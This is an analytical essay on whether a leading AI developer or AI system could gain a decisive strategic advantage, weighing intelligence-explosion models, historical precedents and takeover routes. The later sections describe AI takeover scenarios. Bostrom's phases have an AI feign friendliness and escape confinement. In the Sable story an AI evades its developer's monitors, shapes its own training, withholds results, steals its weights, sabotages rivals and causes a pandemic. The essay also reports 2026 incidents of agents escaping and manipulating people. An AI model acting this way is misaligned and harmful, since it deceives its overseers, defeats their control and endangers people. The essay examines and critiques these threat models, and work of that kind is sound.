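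return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1

Each number is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1 per cent. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles twice while effort doubles once, the return is two. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a developer needs less computing power to reach a given result. Better algorithms have cut the time it takes to train a model to the level of GPT-2 by a factor of about 700 since 2019.

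To see how the condition works, suppose algorithms improve by 1 per cent. This makes the AI more capable, which adds research effort, which improves the algorithms again. If the product is 0.6, the next improvement is 0.6 per cent, the one after that is 0.36 per cent, and the total gain levels off at about 2.5 per cent. If the product is 1.2, each improvement is larger than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues show that even if AI did all the research, an explosion wouldn't have to follow, because returns to research could shrink too fast. I. J. Good had thought an explosion would unquestionably follow once machines could design better machines.

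They then put rough numbers into the condition, estimating that progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Reports from engineers suggest the gain has been about 9 per cent a point since coding agents appeared. The 15 per cent threshold makes sense if each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes about twice the research effort of the one before. Epoch's data imply that such a doubling adds around 4.5 points to a model's score. To sustain progress, those 4.5 points must roughly double research effort, which requires a gain of about 15 per cent a point. At 9 per cent a point, they raise it by only about half.

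By that estimate the loop is too weak now, though the authors also find that it is getting stronger. The 9 per cent comes from people's reports of their own productivity, which are unreliable, and the companies publish almost nothing on how much computing power their AI researchers use. Two of the authors, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

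### Bottlenecks

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going into experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. A hundred times as many AI researchers with the same number of chips would spend much of their time waiting to run experiments. They might choose experiments better or learn more from small ones, but nobody knows how much that would make up for the shortage of chips. The one study that tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power was inconclusive.

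Progress can also stall because AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose a training run has two necessary steps, each using half the computing power, and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient. The run still needs 50.5 per cent of the original computing power, so the overall gain is less than twofold until AI improves the other step too. Some improvements also have a ceiling. Software that uses chips at 50 per cent of their capacity can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect limits like these to produce growth spurts, periods of acceleration that later fade.

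A spurt could be enough for a takeover, since the leader needs superiority only for as long as the attack lasts. But the acceleration might stay narrow. An AI could become excellent at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the results, but improve less at work that is harder to check. Its lead would then be large in AI research but perhaps only slight in whatever a takeover requires.

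Chip bottlenecks slow every company, but they slow the one with the most chips least, so they do not necessarily help the follower. A leader that also has the most computing power could keep its lead through a modest acceleration, while a leader with few chips would have to rely on secret algorithms.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research today

Better algorithms already account for a large part of AI progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. The other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect for the whole process of building a model range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic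 trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is less than outsiders had assumed.

Algorithmic progress can help both the leader and the follower. A company can hide an algorithm more easily than a giant data centre, which is visible from the air. But a rival that learns the algorithm may need only modest computing power to match the leader's model. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a rival whose algorithms are six months behind needs about 2.4 times as much computing power as the leader to get the same result. If algorithmic progress became twice as fast, the rival would need six times as much.

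The best measurement of AI's own contribution is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

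METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not. It also found that AI working fully on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

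Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 per cent figure. When AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a reason to buy more chips for their experiments, and those chips also speed up progress. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. Quadrupling labour alone makes progress about 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling both makes it four times as fast. Once he counts the extra computing power, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because experiments draw on a different budget. If Tadepalli is right, a rival with plenty of chips can reproduce the speed-up more easily, while one without them will struggle even with equally good AI.

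Other evidence points to a real but uncertain acceleration. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before, though some of his colleagues disagree. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities named in its title are also becoming harder to measure. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

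An acceleration can also have ordinary causes, such as new training methods that speed up the whole industry without any company's AI having improved itself. Epoch AI found that top scores on its index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

In the decisive-advantage scenario, the leader's speed matters only relative to its rivals'. Suppose the leader now moves at twice the old pace and the follower at one and a half times. After a year, the leader has made what used to be two years of progress and the follower one and a half. The follower needs four months at its new pace to cover the difference, so the lead grows by four months a year. If both had doubled their pace, the lead in time would not have changed.

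METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. That could mean Anthropic has sped up more than the others, but METR suggests instead that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The public indexes don't show one company steadily pulling away, probably in part because the leading companies all have good coding agents, which anyone can buy. This would change if a company kept a much better AI researcher for itself.

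### Why leads usually erode

Christiano expects takeoff to be continuous. He argues that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the economy, somebody will have built a slightly worse one that is already valuable enough to attract money and competitors. He turned this into a testable forecast that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If he is right, governments and rival companies will have lived with very capable AI for some time before the most dangerous systems appear.

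But continuity alone doesn't protect the follower. Davidson's curve has no jumps, and the ratio still reaches 26. Christiano's argument also depends on innovations spreading between companies, which he thinks happens through trade. In his view, Kokotajlo's model leaves out the fact that companies constantly pay to use one another's private innovations. A company that refuses to sell its technology earns less, buys fewer chips and falls behind competitors that do sell.

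Kokotajlo replied that this holds in the long run, but that investors can support a company for several years, especially if they think it is about to dominate the world. Current finances support his argument on this point. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment pays for most of what AI companies spend, so a leading company could probably give up some sales for a while. It is less clear whether it could still buy as many chips as its rivals with no product to show investors.

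Christiano and Kokotajlo disagree less than it seems. Christiano accepts that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerates. He doubts that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo imagines a company using advanced technology to gain control of the US government through lobbying and activism rather than by fighting it, quite possibly after the company's own AI has taken it over.

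Sytsma offers the most systematic study of when an early lead lasts. His model tracks the gaps between a leading and a following economic bloc in AI quality, adoption and hardware. The lead tends to grow because good AI encourages wider use, use produces data and experience that improve the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Imitation and saturation tend to shrink the lead.

A lead can feed on itself in this model even if better AI does not directly speed up AI research. When hardware is plentiful, the condition is

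β × ρ > λₓ × λ_z

where β is how much the AI improves through use, ρ is how much better AI increases use, and the two λs are the rates at which the quality gap and the usage gap would close by themselves. (Sytsma writes those rates as negative numbers, which makes no difference to the product.) In one of his examples β and ρ are both 0.9 and both gaps close at a rate of 0.2. Since 0.81 is far more than 0.04, the leader runs away. In another, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and the gaps close at 0.25. Then 0.005 is less than 0.0625, and the follower catches up.

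Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The gap closed in about 20 per cent of runs, and in about half of all runs the leader was at least 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common. When capital moved quickly, they appeared in 46 per cent of runs with a three-month head start and 62 per cent with a two-year one. But how often the follower caught up depended on the strength of the feedback and barely on the head start.

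These shares depend on the model's assumptions, so they shouldn't be read as probabilities. About 96 per cent of the runs that ended in a 100-fold gap included an intelligence explosion, meaning that a lead in AI quality directly increased its own growth. Sytsma drew the number that controls this evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62 per cent of all runs had such an explosion by assumption. A 100-fold gap appeared in roughly three-quarters of those runs and about one in twenty of the others. In the model, then, early leads tend to become overwhelming if a lead in AI quality speeds up its own growth and the benefit stays with the leader. Otherwise, they rarely become extreme within 20 years.

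The process in the model is also slow, with the 100-fold gap taking about ten years on average to appear even with an intelligence explosion. The model assumes that people keep control of their AI, and it measures income, which is only one part of power.

### Could the leader outgrow the rest of the world?

Davidson asks whether a country could gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone, by growing until it produced more than 99 per cent of world output. It might if AI and robots can do all work, because an economy could then turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output, and the largest economy would grow fastest. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth that much.

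Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to grow alone, the countries producing the other three quarters could trade with one another and outgrow it as a single larger economy. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than 50 per cent of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks the AI leader could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

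No country can make everything it needs, and advanced chips in particular depend on suppliers in many countries. A sudden break in trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. Davidson thinks a leader with more than half of world output might accept that loss, because an economy that doubles every year or faster would soon recover. The leader could also reduce its dependence on trade gradually, or threaten a break to negotiate terms that let it keep pulling ahead.

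Davidson finds it much harder to answer the objection that technology will diffuse to followers, who can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. To prevent this, the leader would have to stop spies and hackers and keep its own companies from selling abroad. Davidson gives the example of American AI directing German workers in German factories to build advanced robots. Both sides would profit, but the robots would be in Germany, where they could build more robots. Since most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, he expects much of the new physical technology to end up abroad.

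Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. A democracy would struggle to do this, because it would have to give up profitable trade and exclude friendly countries. He thinks the United States and its allies are more likely to extend their existing chip export controls in order to outgrow authoritarian states. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also try.

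A single company would find it easier to coordinate such an effort but has a much smaller base to grow from. In Davidson's scenario, it first gains a monopoly on the best AI and then has to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before a competitor catches up. Other owners hold about $400 trillion in machines, buildings and other productive assets. Suppose the company starts with $1 trillion and has nine months. If its capital doubles every month, it ends with $512 trillion, more than all the other owners combined.

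Doubling every month is an extreme assumption. Davidson estimated that, soon after AI could do all human work, physical capital would take about a year to double. At that rate, $1 trillion grows to only about $1.7 trillion in nine months and takes more than eight years to pass $400 trillion. He later came to think the company had a better chance, because a software intelligence explosion might come first and give it much better AI to design self-replicating machines. Even then, the company would have to build the machines while the government watched, and the government would have strong security reasons to intervene.

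## How large a lead has been enough in the past

On Davidson's growth curve, a three-month lead can become a 26-fold advantage, but the curve doesn't show whether that is enough to conquer anyone. The only evidence comes from earlier leads. For each one, it helps to ask how big the lead was and over whom, how long it lasted, whether the leader used it, and what stopped it. People who cite history on this subject often look only at the size of the lead and tend to pick cases in which the leader won.

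### Thirty years ahead of the whole world

Kokotajlo claimed that a country 30 years ahead could have conquered the world. To support this, he rated countries on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 per cent of the time. He put Germany in 1939 about 400 points above Poland, and also about 400 points above the entire world of 1910.

His evidence is mostly about weapons. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships appeared, and those steamships were obsolete a decade or so later. By "obsolete" he means that a single new ship could defeat the entire old fleet. He thinks planes fighting others from 30 years earlier would be safe until they ran out of ammunition. He also points to the small industrial countries that defeated sprawling empires in the colonial period.

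Kokotajlo says he is no historian, and these are his own assertions. They are plausible for a single battle, but a conquest lasts longer and uses up fuel, steel and shells. One critic objected to the German example on this ground, arguing that Germany in 1939 depended on foreign trade, including Soviet supplies until 1941, and that tsarist Russia could not have provided the same goods. Germany also lacked the fuel and munitions reserves to complete the conquest, and the factories of 1910 could not have made up the shortage. The critic expected Germany to take Europe as fast as its tanks could advance, until they ran out of petrol. Kokotajlo replied that Germany would conquer western Europe before its economy collapsed, or rebuild its industry in a year or two, but he conceded that the critic might be right.

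The same critic offered Afghanistan as a real test. When the United States invaded in 2001, most of the serious weapons in the country dated from the Soviet war that ended in 1989. The Americans overthrew the government within weeks but lost the war twenty years later. Controlling a country evidently takes a larger lead than destroying its army.

The supply problem is worse for AI, because a lead in AI research at first yields designs that still have to be built. An admiral in 1850 with the plans for a 1906 battleship would have gained nothing until his shipyards could build one. Kokotajlo converts 30 years into a few months, which works only if factories and weapons production speed up as much as AI research does.

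No state has ever been 30 years ahead of everyone else, so the claim has no direct test. Kokotajlo thinks that any great power of 1910 could have taken over Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but as he recalls, spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out.

### The American atomic monopoly

Only the United States had atomic weapons from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. In theory, the United States could have used this four-year lead to forbid anyone else to build a bomb.

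The United States had very few bombs during its nuclear monopoly. The US Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* lists 2 in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Defeating the Soviet Union was estimated at the time to require about 400, according to Abrahamson (2002), in *The Sandia Pioneers*. The stockpile passed that number in 1951, two years after the monopoly had ended. Hardly anyone knew how small it was. President Harry Truman learned its true state only in 1947, and a witness remembered him looking "grim and gray". In 1949, Senator Brien McMahon said that only a few officials knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010).

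The bombs were also hard to use. The standard type, Fat Man, weighed more than 10,000 pounds, and a crew had to assemble it shortly before a raid. Its batteries took a day to charge and needed recharging after three days. Its plutonium core gave off so much heat that it would soften the explosives around it within hours. Assembly had originally taken a team of scientists about a week, and by 1946 many of those scientists had returned to civilian jobs. Army officers began to learn the work in August 1946 and held their first major field exercise, with six bombs, in November 1947. According to *History of the Nuclear Stockpile*, by Norris, Cochran and Arkin, even the improved 1947 model was too big, too heavy and too slow to assemble.

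The United States also had trouble delivering its bombs. The B-29 bomber could not fly from the United States to Soviet targets and back, so the Air Force needed bases abroad. In 1947 it had only 22 B-29s that could carry an atomic bomb, according to Jacob Battle in a report published at West Point, and a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, kept the bombs. By January 1949 there were more than 120 suitable aircraft and six assembly teams, according to Weapons and Warfare. American planners thought that without a devastating atomic response the Soviet army could reach the Rhine in a day and soon occupy all of Europe except Britain and Scandinavia. A failed ultimatum might therefore have led to Soviet occupation of the countries the United States most wanted to protect.

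Some senior officers and other hawks still wanted to start a preventive war before the Soviet Union had its own bombs. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* notes that the idea never got past a strategy exercise. Dwight Eisenhower objected to the expected death toll: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

Truman was even less inclined to use the advantage. *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein, 2025) describes a meeting in July 1948, a few weeks after the Soviet Union began to blockade Berlin. The defence secretary, James Forrestal, asked Truman to hand the bombs over to the armed forces. Truman answered that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people, and he turned the request down two days later. In September he tacitly approved a policy that left any decision to use the bomb to the president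 alone. He told military leaders that he would give the order if it became necessary, but he saw the bomb as a last resort in a war and did not want to start one.

Weakness only partly explains why the United States did not issue the Soviet Union an ultimatum. In 1946 and 1947, an ultimatum would have been largely a bluff. But by 1952 the United States had 841 bombs and the Soviet Union still had little means of striking back at American cities, so much of the American restraint in those later years must have come from unwillingness. The American monopoly on the bomb did not by itself make the Soviet Union cautious either. The Soviet Union backed a communist coup in Czechoslovakia and blockaded Berlin before it had any bombs.

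The monopoly also spurred the Soviet Union on. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* recounts that Truman expected a great geopolitical advantage from it and did not foresee how fiercely Joseph Stalin would react. Stalin told his scientists that Hiroshima had destroyed the equilibrium, and demanded a bomb in the shortest possible time. Spies in the American project passed on technical information, but the Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium.

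Nobody knows exactly how much time the spying saved the Soviet Union. If it saved two years, the American monopoly would otherwise have lasted until 1951, when the American stockpile passed 400 bombs. The spies may therefore have ended the monopoly just before the stockpile became large enough to win a war. The United States later gained other leads, for instance with the hydrogen bomb and more accurate missiles. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) concludes that the Soviet Union eventually matched each one, and that the United States could never sustain its superiority or take advantage of it.

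### The conquests of Mexico and Peru

The Spanish conquistadors of the sixteenth century had no such reluctance. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés took the emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled through him until the city rebelled and drove the Spaniards out. He came back with a much larger army and took the city in 1521. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the still larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers. He ambushed the emperor, Atahualpa, at a meeting and held him captive for months while giving orders through him. He then killed Atahualpa and took the capital with the help of some Inca generals.

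*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo 2020) uses these conquests to argue that an AI could take over without almost magical technology or more power than the rest of the world combined. The Spaniards had neither. Their guns took about two minutes to reload, and many of the men swapped their steel armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He thinks the Spaniards' other advantage was strategic and diplomatic cunning, which came from experience. Pizarro had interviewed Cortés beforehand, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico.

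His third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Albuquerque's enemies had gunpowder too, and in several battles they had more cannons. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI could win with existing weapons if it were somewhat better than its opponents at strategy, persuasion and military software. He imagines a human faction with AI advisers defeating one without them, and the advisers ending up in charge.

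The picture of 500 men against millions leaves out most of Cortés's army. In Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021), the archaeologist David Carballo calls that version a "blatant falsehood". The state of Tlaxcala, which had resisted the Aztecs for decades, gave Cortés tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food and a refuge. By Kokotajlo's own figures, about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies made the final assault on Tenochtitlan, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. Spaniards therefore made up about 1% of the attackers, and the two armies may have been about equal in size.

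The conquests also took longer than in the popular story. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall denies that small numbers of Spaniards brought down great empires with stunning speed. A Publishers Weekly review sums up his account as "in many respects a civil war between natives". In Peru, the puppet emperor Manco Inca escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. Spain did not fully control the region until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

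Kokotajlo can accept most of this. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes takeover as a largely diplomatic process, in which a small force wins a fight, gains allies and uses them in the next fight. On that account, the Spaniards could win without being stronger than an empire, as long as they were useful enough for its enemies to join them. Carballo explains that powerful states in the region usually demanded tribute and left local rulers in place, so the allies expected much the same from Spain. They misjudged what the Spaniards wanted, and people could make the same mistake about an AI that offered them an alliance.

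Disease is the most disputed factor. Matthew Barnett, a critic of Kokotajlo's essay, argued that smallpox and other Old World diseases explain the conquests better than technology or strategy do. Smallpox killed an Inca emperor and his successor before Pizarro arrived, and the war over the succession had only just ended when he came. Barnett added that Europeans did not manage to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had weapons no better than the Aztecs'. Africans had immunity to the diseases that devastated the Americas.

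Kokotajlo at first conceded that his lesson might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the concession after reading more history. He reports in *Predictions questions about conquistadors* that smallpox also ravaged Tlaxcala, and that Cortés had controlled Mexico for several months before the disease arrived. He estimates that Cortés had a more than 10 per cent chance of winning without smallpox, and possibly more than 50. However, he relied on a single nineteenth-century history, and at the low end of his range Cortés would probably have lost without the epidemic. The objection that the conquests depended on disruption is even stronger for Peru, where disease helped to start the civil war.

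Albuquerque had no epidemic to help him, but he also conquered much less. *Myths of military revolution*, an article by the political scientist Jason Sharman, argues that military innovation mattered little to European expansion before the Industrial Revolution. Europeans succeeded by finding local allies, and above all by deferring to powerful states in Asia and Africa. Some of their largest efforts failed. Portugal and the Habsburgs committed many men and much money to North Africa and gained little, according to *Empires of the Weak*, the Asian Review of Books' review of Sharman's book on the subject. Kokotajlo found Albuquerque by looking for a third success, so we can't use his three cases to estimate how often such attempts work.

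The contrast between America and Asia also counts against his view that a modest edge in technology is enough. The Aztecs and Incas had no iron or horses, which Old World armies had used for more than two thousand years. According to ICT News, even Restall, who plays down guns and horses, lists Spanish steel among the causes of the Aztec defeat, alongside disease and political rivalries. Europeans of the same period won ports from opponents who had gunpowder, but destroyed empires where the technological gap was wide, the population was sick and there were enemies nearby.

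### Where the precedents fail for AI

Truman's reluctance protected the world, but nobody can count on the same reluctance from a misaligned system, which might not care about mass death and would have no voters to answer to. A government in control of a powerful AI would be closer to Truman's position. Secrecy also matters, and *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* distinguishes capabilities that an actor can reveal and still use from those that work only as a surprise. The United States could gain from merely having its bombs because the threat was public. An AI that announced its plans would give people a reason to shut it down, so it would have less use for ultimatums and more reason to attack without warning. If it expected rivals to catch up, it might take the first opportunity that looked good enough. But it could lose everything if it failed, so it might also wait if it was unsure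 of winning.

An AI's dependence on human industry is a larger handicap than any of these earlier leaders had. The United States owned reactors, factories and an air force, and two years after Hiroshima it still had only 13 bombs. An AI would start without any of these. It could look for human suppliers, as Cortés did in Tlaxcala. But his men could eat captured food, while an AI needs electricity, spare parts and eventually new chips. Those require a working industrial economy, so a war that wrecked the economy would damage the AI too.

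An AI has the advantage of being easy to copy. The army needed fifteen months to go from its first trainees to a field exercise with six bombs. Once one copy of an AI has learned a skill, its developer or the AI itself can give that skill to as many copies as the available chips can run. Cortés lost many of his men in a single night during the retreat from Tenochtitlan and had to find others, whereas an AI could recover even if only one copy survived. But easy copying also helps thieves, because a stolen model is ready to run, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still has to build the bomb.

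The Aztecs and Incas also had nobody with steel and horses on their side. In the decisive-advantage scenario, other developers have their own AI, perhaps a few months behind, and people who have read about Cortés may be slower to trust a powerful stranger. But rivals with equal technology may still fail to stop a takeover. The Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him for mounting an illegal expedition, and Cortés defeated it in a surprise attack and recruited the survivors.

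The atomic bomb was much easier to detect than the start of rapid self-improvement in an AI would be. According to an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive traces of the first Soviet test on paper filters. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe that the monopoly was over until they saw more evidence. No instrument would register the moment an AI began to improve itself rapidly, so rivals could miss the start of a decisive lead, or attack a developer to stop a lead that did not exist.

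## Tracing a route from computers to physical power

An AI that leads the world in research would still have to get from running on other people's computers to controlling armies, factories and territory, or at least to a position where the people who control them couldn't stop it. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science-fiction writer, complains that people who predict extinction get the emphasis backwards, spending tens of thousands of words on the computer science and only two or three vague paragraphs on the killing.

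An analyst can check such a story by listing the steps in its route and working out what the system needs for each one (people, factories, money, secrecy), how long the step takes, and who would notice. The durations, less any overlap, add up to *A*, the attack time in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's formula. People know roughly how long it takes to build a data centre or train a pilot, so an analyst can estimate at least parts of *A*. It matters who would notice because nobody can respond to an attack before seeing some sign of it.

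A common mistake is to write a step that names only its result. "The AI takes over the army" contains dozens of smaller steps, and most of the difficulty is in them. Another mistake is to assume that nobody else acts while the AI carries out its plan. Sceptics often find one broken step and reject the whole claim, though they have ruled out only one route.

### Bostrom's four phases

*Superintelligence 8*, another part of Grace's guide, summarises the four phases of the route Bostrom described in 2014. In the first, before "criticality", researchers build a seed AI that depends on them but becomes more and more useful for improving itself. In the second, the AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement, and an intelligence explosion follows. It may then acquire what Bostrom calls superpowers, such as skill at strategy, hacking, social manipulation, technology research and making money.

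The third phase is covert preparation. The system makes a long-term plan and pretends to be friendly so that nobody shuts it down. If its developers have confined it, it persuades a guard to let it out or hacks its way out. It then gathers money and computers. In the last phase, it is strong enough to act openly. Bostrom thought this phase might begin with a strike that killed people and destroyed any automated systems capable of intelligent opposition. The system might use weapons it had invented or hack existing ones.

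The weak point is Bostrom's definition of a superpower. An ability counts as one only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so a system with a hacking superpower can out-hack everyone else put together, including their AI. The remaining steps look easy because anyone who grants the system this superpower has already assumed that its lead became large enough. If several companies have systems of similar ability, none has a superpower in this sense, and the third phase begins with a much weaker system.

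The phases also have no stated durations. MIRI still expects the same order of events. In MIRI's *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*, the system also seeks more and better hardware. Getting that hardware in complete secrecy is hard, since somebody has to make it, deliver it and supply its electricity.

### The story of Sable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, described the steps from computers to physical power in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its middle chapters tell the story of an AI called Sable, and SuperSummary's study guide to the book retells that story in detail.

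In the Sable story, a company called Galvanic runs an AI called Sable overnight on 200,000 chips to solve hard mathematical problems. Sable reasons in long strings of numbers instead of words, and it gets better when it runs on more machines at once. In sixteen hours it has more than a trillion of these thoughts. Even if each were worth only one English word, a person would need fourteen thousand years to think them all, according to a passage quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a companion to a video version of the story. After an hour, Sable's thinking has changed so much that Galvanic's monitors can no longer detect thoughts about escape.

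Sable has no internet access, but Galvanic will use the night's work to train later versions. Sable repeats certain thoughts while solving problems so that the training will strengthen them. It also holds back a proof of the Riemann hypothesis because the proof would attract too much attention. Galvanic trains the model the next morning and releases it to corporate customers a few days later. The copies on the customers' networks then recognise one another and begin to cooperate.

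They steal the model file and run it on 2,000 chips that nobody is monitoring. Sable wants to make itself smarter, but more training might change its goals, and it doesn't yet understand itself well enough to prevent that. Instead it secretly replaces Galvanic's next small model with one of its own design, which Galvanic releases. Over the next two months, copies of the small model do paid remote work, befriend lonely people, run scams and supply criminals with tools.

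Three months after that, Sable's main worry is other developers. It corrupts their training runs, stirs up scandals, turns researchers against their employers and introduces subtle flaws into chips. It cannot reach some military laboratories because their networks are isolated, so it looks for a way to weaken humanity without losing the industry that keeps it running. It causes a pandemic that gives people cancer. Humanity devotes every available chip to running Sable's small model, which can design a cure for one patient at a time.

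Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of the population is dead, including a disproportionate number of AI researchers, and resistance to automation has disappeared. Robots replace the missing workers as the cancers return. Three years after the night of mathematics, Sable understands itself well enough to improve without changing its goals. It becomes superintelligent and invents molecular factories in about a week. Humanity dies out as Sable remakes the planet.

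| Step | What Sable needs | Time in the story | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass its plans to later versions | A gap in Galvanic's monitoring | One night | Galvanic's engineers |
| Run a copy outside the company | The eight-terabyte model file and 2,000 chips | Not stated | Galvanic's security staff, the chips' owners |
| Gather money and helpers | Secrecy, and people to act for it | Two months | Banks, police, users |
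| Hold back other developers | Access to rival companies and chip makers | Begins about three months later | Engineers whose training runs fail |
| Cause a pandemic | A laboratory and human mistakes | Soon afterwards | Laboratory staff, health authorities |
| Replace workers with robots | Factories and public consent | About two years | Everyone, though people think they need the robots |
| Redesign itself and invent new technology | A large supply of chips | Three years after the start | Few people who could still stop it |

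The steps inside computers take months but the rest take years, so Galvanic's rivals are a bigger problem than the story suggests. Among real companies, the nearest competitor is at most a few months behind, so it would reach Sable's original level about when Sable started sabotaging it. And because Sable does not risk improving itself for most of the three years, ordinary progress elsewhere would overtake it. The plan works only if the sabotage and the pandemic stop nearly every other developer, including military laboratories that Sable cannot enter.

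Yudkowsky and Soares explain on the book's website, in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, that they left out a rival of equal ability partly for realism. AlphaGo, the first AI to beat a human champion at Go, had no real equal when it appeared, and neither did ChatGPT. They also suspect that there is a threshold like the one between chimpanzees and humans and that one AI will cross it first, much as one of two almost identical nuclear reactions can explode while the other dies out. A story with several factions of AI would also have been harder to write. They add that their argument doesn't require such a threshold and that a group of AIs could carry out the same plan. That may be true, but the takeover would then be coordinated rather than unilateral.

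Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* objects to Sable's ability to grow smarter across many machines. The reviewer thinks this invented technique turns a world of many gradually improving AIs into one where a single AI suddenly becomes dangerous, which is what its inventors needed to justify. The video version runs Sable as many separate copies instead, so a similar escape can happen without the technique, but it is harder to see what else would keep the rivals so far behind.

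Yudkowsky and Soares do not defend the details. They explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible route, and that Sable could plausibly have gone straight from the first night to superintelligence. They compare this to playing against the chess program Stockfish, where nobody can predict the moves but the result is easy to predict. Kaveh thinks the comparison fails because the physical world is full of friction and shortages that a chessboard lacks. Chess also gives both players the same pieces. A strong program can lose to a weaker player if it starts with too few, and an AI with only servers starts without an army or a power station.

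The early steps have become easier to believe since the book came out. A year later, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) point out that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet and began hacking other companies in July. Large groups of these agents worked together to get resources. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the AI manipulated people. These events resemble the steps in the second and third rows of the table, but no AI has yet done anything comparable to those in the later rows.

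### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AIs would not need to be smarter than people to defeat them, because there could be so many AIs. He compares the AIs to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down our civilisation using only the internet.

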